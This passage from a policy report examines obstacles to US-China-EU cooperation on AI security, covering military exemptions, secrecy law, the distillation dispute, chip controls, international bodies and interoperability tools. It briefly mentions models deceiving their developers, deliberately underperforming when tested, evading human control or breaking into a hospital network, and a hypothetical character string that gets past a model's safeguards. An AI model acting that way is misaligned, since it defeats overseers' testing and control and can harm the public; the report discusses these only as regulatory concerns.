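Different definitions thus mainly obstruct common approval of products, and they matter much less for a warning about a model that has escaped control.

### Military exemptions

The three systems are most alike on military AI, which all of them leave largely outside their civilian rules. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). According to *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, this is because national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states and international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

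The recital also covers mixed uses. A company that sells the same image-recognition system to armies and farmers has to comply with the Act. But if an army buys a system made for farmers and uses it to find targets, the Act does not cover that use. The boundary is unclear in places because, as a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog points out, national security is hard to separate from public security. Police forces that hunt terrorists, for example, protect both.

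The closest American equivalent of this exemption is in the guidance for federal agencies, which does not apply to AI in a "National Security System", according to the legal briefing *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. In China the exemption is mostly implicit. The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public, so they do not cover the military's own systems. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

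A government could therefore learn everything about a rival's commercial chatbots without learning anything about the systems it fears most. It also cannot assume that the chatbots are harmless. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. Chinese officials know that the Pentagon also uses commercial AI.

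All three systems already exempt the armed forces, so making their laws identical would not help. Governments make this exemption because they want to be free to compete with other states and, if necessary, fight them. To cover military AI, they would have to make commitments directly to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missiles.

### Secrecy and company confidentiality

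Regulators learn things about AI models that they may not pass on. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires European authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. They may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only where necessary, and only under an arrangement with that regulator that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Act's preamble (reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 167* page) presents such protection as a condition of "trustful and constructive cooperation" among Europe's own authorities.

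Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised the Act for treating publication and confidential disclosure to a regulator as the same. Publishing technical details can help competitors copy a product, whereas a regulator has a strict legal duty to protect the details it receives. This is a fair criticism of secrecy within Europe, but it is less convincing when the regulator belongs to a rival state, because a company may see little difference between publishing its methods and giving them to a government that supports its competitors.

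American and Chinese laws also limit what information can be shared abroad. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority, and the hacking tests under Trump's June order are classified. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Its revised law on state secrets, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if disclosed. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign regulator why a model had failed, without first getting permission, might therefore break the law.

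Suppose the EU's AI Office discovered that adding a certain string of characters to a question made a popular model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Other governments would need the string to check whether their own companies' models had the same fault. The Office could probably issue a general warning, since Article 78 allows warnings, but without a confidentiality arrangement it might have to withhold the test results that would make the warning useful.

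If all three had a provision like Article 78, each would have a legal route for sharing such results, so this obstacle is partly regulatory. But each government would still have to decide whether to trust the others' promises of confidentiality, and the United States is unlikely to trust China's while it accuses Chinese companies of taking American secrets. Officials could more easily share facts that reveal little about a model's design, such as when an incident happened and what kind of system was involved.

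### Policies that don't last

Governments have reason to doubt any promise that depends on current AI policy, because it changes so often. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule only in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so for 18 months companies were unsure which parts still applied. US allies, as well as China, had objected to the rule.

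The European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI before they began to apply, citing "implementation challenges". China's leaders can change policy without a vote or a public explanation, and in 2022 they cancelled several military channels with the United States at short notice.

Promises between leaders are no more secure. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, which is a short time for an agreement on frontier research. The trade truce between the two countries currently runs only until January 10, 2027.

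Identical laws would not solve this problem, since any of the three could repeal its own. Leaders change policy because of elections, lobbying and unexpected events, and this affects friends as well as rivals, so rivalry is not the main cause. But rivalry makes it more dangerous to rely on a policy that may not last. A European cloud company that planned around the Diffusion Rule lost some time and money, whereas a state that slowed its research because of a rival's law could fall behind permanently if the rival then repealed it. A treaty would be harder to abandon, though the United States withdrew from treaties on missile defence in 2002 and intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

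### The distillation dispute

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

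According to the agencies, the companies had sent millions of requests to American models since late 2024, using fraudulent accounts, cloud providers and resellers to hide where the requests came from. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which can reveal reasoning that the developer keeps hidden. The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that being aware of the activity is less than directing it.

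In a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry called distillation neutral and common, and did not deny that Chinese companies use it. It accused the United States of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models. The ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The accusation of double standards has some merit, since American AI companies face lawsuits for training models on copyrighted work. But Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems.

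Chinese documents support part of the American case. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 papers, patents, company filings and official records, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, built 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

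A shared law on distillation would help a little. The practice is not illegal in itself, so the American and Chinese governments have no agreed standard for judging a complaint. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials replied that distillation was standard practice but that they were open to acting against theft. They made no firm commitments, but a shared definition of theft would at least give negotiators a starting point for later talks.

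But American objections extend to Chinese models that break no law. In October the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Beijing protested (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). On November 20, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The foreword compares them to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers installed because it was cheap and good enough, and which cost billions of dollars to remove after Washington acted. Changes to Chinese AI law would not remove the American fear of depending on a rival.

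The September advisory could also weaken confidence in American models. The agencies suggested that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would unknowingly get worse answers. A Chinese laboratory that discovered such tampering would have good reason to doubt any safety data from an American model.

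### Chip controls on the eve of a summit

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent access to them in other countries. On November 16, the Commerce Department filed a rule to stop this, and it took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. As Morrison Foerster explains, exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is about the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

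BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also the main American spokesman on the AI dialogue with China, so his department was tightening controls on China while he prepared to discuss safety with Chinese officials.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against common understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry likewise accused Washington of departing from the leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement identified the promise that the United States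 had supposedly broken. Perhaps Chinese officials took the friendlier tone of 2026 to imply a restraint on chips that the Americans never intended to offer.

Trump added to the confusion when he was asked about a delay in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. He suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The remark gives Chinese negotiators a reason to treat export controls as negotiable, and gives critics in Congress a reason to suspect that the administration is compromising security for good relations with China.

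Making the two countries' rules identical would make this obstacle worse. If China copied the American rule and swapped the country names, each country would shut out the other's companies. Such rules depend on a company's nationality, not on how its home country regulates AI. The new control covers a Chinese-owned customer of a data centre in Malaysia but not a German-owned one, even though Germany applies the EU's AI Act and the United States has no comparable federal law.

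The rule might help cooperation in one way. The Associated Press reports that it requires foreign data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users, and inspectors checking a limit on AI training would want similar records. But China has little reason to help keep records meant to exclude its companies.

So far the two governments have kept talking despite the accusations and the controls. But the accusations and controls do prevent cooperation that requires one side to show the other how its models work, or to accept a limit on its computing while the other tries to reduce its supply of chips.

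### How unlike systems agreed on missiles

States can cooperate on security even when their domestic systems differ greatly. The United States had private companies, competitive elections and a free press, while the Soviet Union had a planned economy, a single party and censorship. They still agreed to limit missile defences and long-range missiles in 1972, and to abolish a whole class of missiles in 1987.

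The United States and the Soviet Union also faced obstacles much like those in AI. In the talks before the 1972 agreements, the Soviet side wanted to count as "strategic" any weapon that could reach the other's territory, including American aircraft based in Europe. The Americans wanted to count only weapons of intercontinental range. The negotiators left the aircraft out and limited missile launchers on land and in submarines. Dong's contrast between objective nuclear dangers and disputed AI ones is too sharp, because the two governments had to bargain over which weapons were the threat even though physicists could measure a blast.

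The Soviet Union was even more secretive than AI companies are. During the talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's own civilians. The negotiators worked around this secrecy by relying largely on American figures for Soviet forces and choosing limits that satellites could check. Export controls did not prevent agreement either. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology, including computers, to communist countries through a committee called CoCom.

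The difference between the American and Soviet systems also does not explain when the two countries agreed. The systems differed about as much in 1979 as in 1972, but the state of the rivalry changed when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The invasion ended any real chance that the US Senate would approve a second treaty on long-range weapons.

Domestic systems may still affect how much an agreement can require. The 1972 agreements had no intrusive inspections, but the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987, after Gorbachev had begun to open up the country. An AI agreement would also have to bind private companies, but countries could do this through different laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to pass its own law against chemical weapons and opens private factories to inspection, and both democracies and dictatorships have joined it.

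### What identical rules would fix

Common rules would largely remove the obstacle of different tests and approvals and provide legal routes for sharing confidential findings. They would not affect the exemption of military AI, the distillation accusations or the chip controls, which come mainly from rivalry. Whether Washington and Beijing used the new legal routes would also depend on rivalry. Unstable policy comes mostly from domestic politics, and the United States and the EU would have to deal with it regardless of China.

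Harmonising AI laws would do more for a company that wants to sell one model in three markets than for a government worried about a rival's secret laboratory. Regulatory obstacles matter once governments want to cooperate. An official who finds a dangerous fault and wants to warn another country still needs a law that allows them to share the details.

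## Should AI security rest on trusted allies or on bodies open to all?

An official who finds a dangerous fault in an AI model has to decide which countries to tell. If only close allies learn the details, fewer people can exploit the fault, but every other country stays exposed. Warning all governments protects more people, unless one of them uses the warning to plan an attack. Governments face much the same choice when they set up international bodies for AI security.

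Governments that already trust each other can form a closed group and exchange test questions about biological weapons, or methods of defeating a model's safeguards, because each thinks the others are unlikely to misuse them. But such a group excludes the rival whose laboratories worry its members most. A body open to all states can include that rival, though its members will share only what they are willing to let the rival see, so they can usually agree on less.

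### The network of testing institutes

The most developed circle is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI models. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a notice from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

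The network has run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta that anyone can download, and found that small differences in method could change its scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls this test a "proof-of-concept". The second test, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) reports that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and that automated graders did not always agree with human ones.

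The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, models that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. The institutes looked for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran the hacking tests. The testers focused more on how to carry out such tests than on how the models performed.

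This work is useful for trust because two governments that get different scores for the same model may each suspect the other of hiding something when they only used different settings. But the institutes worked largely with models and test questions that anyone could obtain, so the exercises are weak evidence that members would share real secrets. The United States, home to most frontier models, was also missing from the second and third tests. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants in the third, every member except the United States.

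At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026), the standards agency that includes the American institute, wrote that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

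The network completed its first guidance for outside testers in July 2026. It covers how to choose tests, make scores comparable and get a model to perform at its best. Since the guidance is public, a Chinese laboratory can follow it too. Canada's institute suggested that testers publish their aims and methods but withhold data on weapons and hacking, as well as details of how they got past a model's safeguards. On that principle, a circle of allies needs to keep only a small part of its work secret.

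### "Trusted partners" at the G7

At their June 2026 summit in Évian, France, the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) discussed giving "trusted partners" access to restricted American models. Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic, DeepMind, and the G7* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting and promotes its own trust scheme, describes a lunch at which AI executives addressed the leaders.

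Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape AI rules. Amodei wanted it to include organised access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a broader international forum to set accepted standards for testing advanced systems. The summit produced no binding commitments.

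Five days earlier the American government had barred all foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed Washington's recognition that such models can be dangerous but called the export controls "strictly nationalist". He had a point, since the directive treated French engineers the same as Chinese ones. Allies had no warning that would have let them prepare, and their alliances did not oblige Washington to give one.

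*Safer together*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposed that testing institutes specialise and rely on each other's work, but warned that political shifts could end the cooperation and leave a country without a skill it needed. The danger is greater when one member owns most of the models. A group built on access to those models makes the other members dependent on the United States and gives them little evidence of whether it will keep its word. Allies also hedge against each other. For example, the world learned in 2013 that American intelligence had monitored the phone of Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel.

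### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, both limited to civilian uses. In February 2026 it appointed 40 experts to the first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, over American objections. The panel produces a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to all member states. Delegates discussed the panel's early work at the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026, and a session in New York should follow in 2027.

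Neither body can make law. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, adds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The panel could still help with the lack of any agreed measure of AI's dangers, a problem Dong identified. If American and Chinese scientists sign the same finding on how often models evade human control, officials in both countries will find it harder to dismiss the danger as the other side's propaganda. But the panel depends on published research and what governments and companies choose to share, so it will know least about secret projects.

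### China's plan and its new organisation

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan calls for common testing systems and for countries to share information about AI threats, but it is one government's statement and is not binding. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

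A year later 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists all eight). Yicai reported that by November 9 the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

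Three states must ratify the agreement, not just sign it, before it takes effect. China ratified it first, through a decision of its legislature's Standing Committee on November 6. The organisation then needed two more ratifications before it could legally begin work.

WAICO will have a Secretariat and a Council in which each member has a seat. Magliveras explains that the Council must first try to reach consensus and may then decide by two thirds of the members present and voting, as long as two thirds of all members attend. If all 38 states ratified and only the minimum of 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough, fewer than half the membership. (For the original 29 states he gives 13 votes, but it should be 14.) If only three states ratified, two of them could hold a valid meeting.

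The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's functions include matching AI suppliers with buyers, training officials and engineers, and coordinating rules and technical standards. None involves inspecting laboratories or punishing a member. Magliveras thinks the Council might one day adopt binding rules, but Xinhua reported that joining would place no unnecessary limits on a country's AI development or on its dealings with others. A government that joined on that understanding would have good reason to object if the Council later tried to limit its research.

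The organisation's three declared priorities are building members' abilities in AI, arranging practical cooperation and supporting the UN, so security isn't its first concern either. China has also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). Many of the members have few data centres and no frontier laboratory, so they care more about getting AI than about restraining it. Opening a body to every state therefore changes what its members discuss as well as how much they can agree on.

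### The G20 as a middle way

The G20 has a fixed membership, like a circle of trusted allies, but it includes the United States, China, Russia and the EU. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and used a meeting of ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to win support for what it calls the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. Nair (2026), in *Three Incompatible AI Governance Models Now Have Multilateral Endorsement*, a commentary on the news site Forkast, describes them as favouring research, commercial use and existing rules for each industry over broad new regulation.

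Nair treats the principles as a third model beside the European and Chinese ones, but doesn't say which governments endorsed them. China's support would matter most, since it would show that China and the United States could accept one text outside their bilateral talks. Even then, a text about investment and light regulation would barely cover stolen models or loss of control. The forum also depends heavily on its host. Trump announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the 2026 summit in Miami.

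| Body | United States | European Union | China | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | Member | Member | Outside | Run joint tests and publish guidance |
| G7 | Member | Takes part | Outside | Coordinate access and export policy |
| G20 | Member and 2026 host | Member | Member | Adopt voluntary principles |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Entitled to take part, but opposed the panel | Entitled to take part | Entitled to take part | Publish assessments and hold discussions |
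| WAICO | Outside | Outside | Founder and host | Train, trade and coordinate standards, once in force |

### Who is excluding whom?

Chinese writers object that the West builds clubs to keep China down. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, Yao and colleagues (2026), researchers at Fudan University, accuse the United States of combining chip controls with research alliances to form small technology circles without China. They cite AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, which includes work on military AI. They contrast these circles with an open network of cooperation that a few countries would not control.

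The charge fairly describes chip policy, which Amodei's proposal at Évian would have extended. The charge fits the testing network less well, because Kenya and Singapore belong to the network and it publishes its guidance. WAICO, the alternative, is also less open than it sounds. Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, but no G7 country or EU member was among the first 37. Those countries stayed away by choice, but the result is a second group without one of the two main AI powers.

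Western governments and companies defend limiting cooperation to trusted allies on two grounds, the first of which is espionage. A government that accuses Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale will not give Chinese officials the methods it uses to test those models. The risk of espionage is a strong reason to protect dangerous test data and details of a model's design, but a poor reason to withhold a warning, which may help defenders more than attackers.

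The other argument for relying on allies is that democracies share values and should write the rules, because authoritarian governments would use AI for repression. Han calls trust based on such shared values "value trust". Shared values matter much more when negotiators decide how police may use facial recognition than when engineers measure whether a model helps someone make nerve gas, since that measurement comes out the same under any political system. Membership in the testing network also follows shared values only loosely. Otherwise India, a large democracy with its own AI safety institute, would presumably belong.

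### The states in between

Under either design, most governments would be following rules that others wrote. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, promotes WAICO on the same grounds, arguing that developing countries are badly under-represented.

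WAICO gives its members equal votes, but that may not give them equal influence. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, notes that most members have limited technical abilities. It leaves open whether the organisation will be plural or will spread Chinese-led standards. A health ministry that builds its services on Chinese models, chips and training courses will tend to adopt the standards that come with them, whatever the Council decides. A ministry that relies on American models has the same problem, and in June 2026 it could have lost access to its best model overnight.

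Yao and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence, writing that a country which connects to one system finds it hard to change later and that smaller states face growing pressure to choose sides. They also describe attempts to escape it. Brazil planned to invest 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) in AI over four years, and India is collecting data in more than 22 of its languages. Malaysia calls its programme sovereign, but part of it runs on Chinese chips and models, which shows how hard full independence is.

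A country can also join more than one group. Kenya is the only country on both the testing network's list and SESEC's list of 37 WAICO members. It can accept training from China and still help decide how the network tests models. Its role in the network is useful because the network's language tests included Swahili, which an American or Chinese developer might have neglected. India is on neither list, though it belongs to the G20.

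Outsiders are most exposed in an emergency. The incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing. If an American model broke into a Brazilian hospital system, Brazil would have no comparable right to a warning, and neither WAICO nor the UN has a duty officer to call. An open body could fix this with few resources by keeping a list of contact points and a standard form for alerts, which would give smaller states emergency help that training courses can't.

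### Does trust inside a circle reduce trust outside it?

A circle of trusted allies can make outsiders more afraid, for the same reason that one state's weapons alarm its neighbours. The effect depends on what the members share. If they pool chips and their best models, a rival must fear falling behind all of them together. In the earlier numerical example, suppose the rival's allies would help it exploit any lead, so that being exploited is worth −2 instead of 0. The threshold for cooperating then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

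Sharing ways to stop a model from escaping doesn't have this effect. China loses nothing if Japan's models become harder to steal or less likely to attack foreign networks, and it gains some protection. The testing network therefore threatens outsiders much less than a coalition whose members trade chips on condition that none go to China.

History is only a rough guide to whether one circle of allies produces another. The Soviet Union and its allies formed the Warsaw Pact in May 1955, days after West Germany joined NATO, but Moscow already controlled much of Eastern Europe, and the distrust was older than either alliance. SESEC traces WAICO to a Chinese initiative of 2023, before the testing network existed, and sees it as the result of years of work on an alternative to existing rules. American chip controls were already in place by then. The network probably did little to cause WAICO,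 though leaving China out made it easier for China to argue for WAICO.

### Admitting a rival by stages

Western allies have admitted a former enemy to their circle before. Russia began to join the G7's political discussions in 1994 and became a full member of the group, by then called the G8, in 1998, though the seven finance ministers kept meeting without it. The other members suspended Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. The members could include Russia on some subjects, exclude it from others and reverse its admission, but sixteen years of membership did not prevent the breach.

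The Missile Technology Control Regime is a closer precedent because it deals with dangerous technology. The G7 countries founded it in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and their parts. Russia had to limit a sale of rocket technology to India before it could join in 1995. China promised in the early 1990s to follow the guidelines from outside and applied for membership in 2004, but the members doubted its export controls and have not let it in. Following the rules as an outsider let China build a record that the members could judge, but its case also shows that this first stage can last for decades.

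Britain tried a two-level design for AI at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. China attended the first day and signed a declaration on AI risks with the United States, the EU and others, while the hosts kept some later sessions for a smaller group. The testing network could copy this, and might begin by inviting Chinese researchers to run the same public tests on a model that anyone can download. Chinese companies publish many such models. Neither side would reveal secrets, and each would learn whether the other reports its results honestly. One possible Chinese partner is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of the country's research institutions set up in 2025.

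Members could next share warnings about faults in widely used models, since a refusal to pass them on would soon become obvious. They should share questions that test for knowledge of biological weapons last, if at all, because they can't take them back after a breach. They would also need to agree in advance how to suspend a member and which decisions require everyone's consent. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, makes decisions by consensus. It admitted China in 2004, and China has since used its position to keep India out.

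## How could different national rules be made to work together?

A company that sells one AI model in New York, Brussels and Shanghai answers to regulators that use different forms, tests and legal terms. Regulators can connect their rules without making them identical, an approach policy papers call interoperability. Wylde's *Governance for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Interoperability* takes a loose definition from a UN expert network, the ability of systems and processes to "communicate and work seamlessly together". Wylde argues that every part of interoperability depends on trust, but the paper is early-stage and doesn't test the idea.

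Regulators could make different national rules work together through translation tables, common reporting formats, mutual recognition of tests, or equivalence findings. Each requires more trust than the one before, because a careless or dishonest foreign regulator could do more harm.

### Translation tables

A translation table, or crosswalk, matches the requirements in one set of rules with the closest requirements in another. In October 2023 the American standards agency NIST and Singapore's media and technology regulator published a crosswalk between NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk and AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit. A company that had followed either could see how much of the other it had already covered.

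A table for frontier models might start with models that deceive the people overseeing them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's law treats a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, defines deception to include a model noticing that it is being tested and deliberately doing badly. In China, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest guidance from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warns of models that deceive testers and hide their real abilities.

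All three texts describe much the same technical fault, but their legal status differs. The first is a law, the second is a voluntary way of complying with a law, and the third is only advice. A good table needs a column for legal status.

Tables could also reduce the confusion over what *anquan* covers. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) describes Chinese guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories, including cyberattacks, data leaks and breaches of "content security". A translator could match cyberattacks with the EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. In the row for banned political content, the translator could leave the EU column blank so that officials would see they had no agreement on it.

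A regulator gives up almost nothing by publishing a table, since it keeps its own rules, tests and decisions. At worst, a company might quote the table against the regulator in a dispute. The regulator can withdraw by correcting the table or taking it down. However, publishing a table doesn't reduce the number of tests anyone has to do.

### Common reporting formats

Regulators that use a common format for reporting AI incidents collect the same facts under the same headings. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) aimed to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible.

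A regulator that adopts a common format for incident reports gives up some control over its own form, because it has to persuade the others before changing the shared part. It still decides which incidents companies must report, and it can add its own questions. If it withdraws, it returns to its old form and loses only the ability to compare its reports with everyone else's. Regulators have to trust each other a little, because each relies on the others to pass on honest answers.

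The best-known common format for AI comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began in 2023 when it chaired the G7. It produced principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD added a reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations answer questions under seven headings, including how they identify risks, protect their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers.

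Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce from the United States, and Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten and SoftBank from Japan. A South Korean private school also took part, so the format isn't only for frontier developers. No Chinese developer reported. In March 2026, the OECD announced a simpler second version on its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page and invited organisations to try it.

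In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, a World Economic Forum article, Callegari and Alaamer hope that the process could become the backbone of practical AI governance. They note that its Friends Group, which supports the principles, has grown to more than 50 countries and regions. But reporting is voluntary, and no regulator audits what the companies write about themselves. The framework also deals mainly with a company's general practices, so an official would learn little from it about what a particular model did on a given day. It is most useful as a template for reporting. If several regulators accepted the same description of how a company manages risk, the company could write it once, and readers could compare it with its competitors' answers.

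### Mutual recognition of tests

Under mutual recognition, each regulator accepts the other's tests or approvals without repeating them. For example, the EU's AI Office might accept an American result on whether a model can help someone make nerve gas, while American officials might accept a European result on hacking. At a United Nations session on AI governance, one co-chair called for "pathways towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing, and certification". For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act already allows testing bodies in a country that has signed an agreement with the EU to carry out the assessments the Act requires.

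A regulator that relies on foreign testers gives up its own examination of the model. If those testers miss a fault, its citizens may suffer, so it has to know how they work. Under the EU's code, a rigorous test uses large enough samples, is run more than once, resembles real use closely enough for the result to carry over, and can be reproduced by someone else. Two regulators could agree on those criteria without agreeing on anything else in each other's law.

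China may test AI safety differently from other countries. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun to build a benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Foreign regulators could consider accepting the benchmark's results only if they could see how it works.

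A regulator withdraws from recognition by giving notice and resuming its own tests, which is difficult if it has let its testers go. To remain able to withdraw, it has to keep paying people to do some of the work that recognition was supposed to save.

### What the 737 MAX crashes changed

American and European aviation regulators rely on each other more than any AI regulators do. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the regulator where an aircraft is designed certifies it. The other regulator validates the certificate, concentrating on selected parts of the design, and accepts many smaller changes without technical review.

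The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so EASA was partly relying on Boeing when it relied on the FAA.

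China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and EASA did so a day later. The FAA still saw no basis for grounding it then, but followed the next day. EASA then insisted on its own design review and test flights. It let the MAX fly again in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, and asked Boeing to develop a further safeguard against faulty sensor readings. EASA's director said the agency would examine American designs more independently in future. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

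Yet neither side ended the agreement. The agreement lets each authority act immediately on a threat to safety, so EASA could ground the aircraft without breaking it. EASA later chose to rely less on the FAA and examine more for itself. The FAA also invited experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's, to review how it had certified the flight controls. Rival states can evidently join such a review when their own passengers fly in the same aircraft.

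The crashes suggest that an AI regulator should check who did the testing before it accepts a foreign result. California largely leaves developers to assess the risks of their own frontier models. A foreign regulator that accepted a report filed under California's law would be taking the company's word, much as EASA partly took Boeing's. The regulator would do better to recognise only named tests by named bodies, and to keep enough staff to examine the riskiest features itself.

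### Equivalence findings

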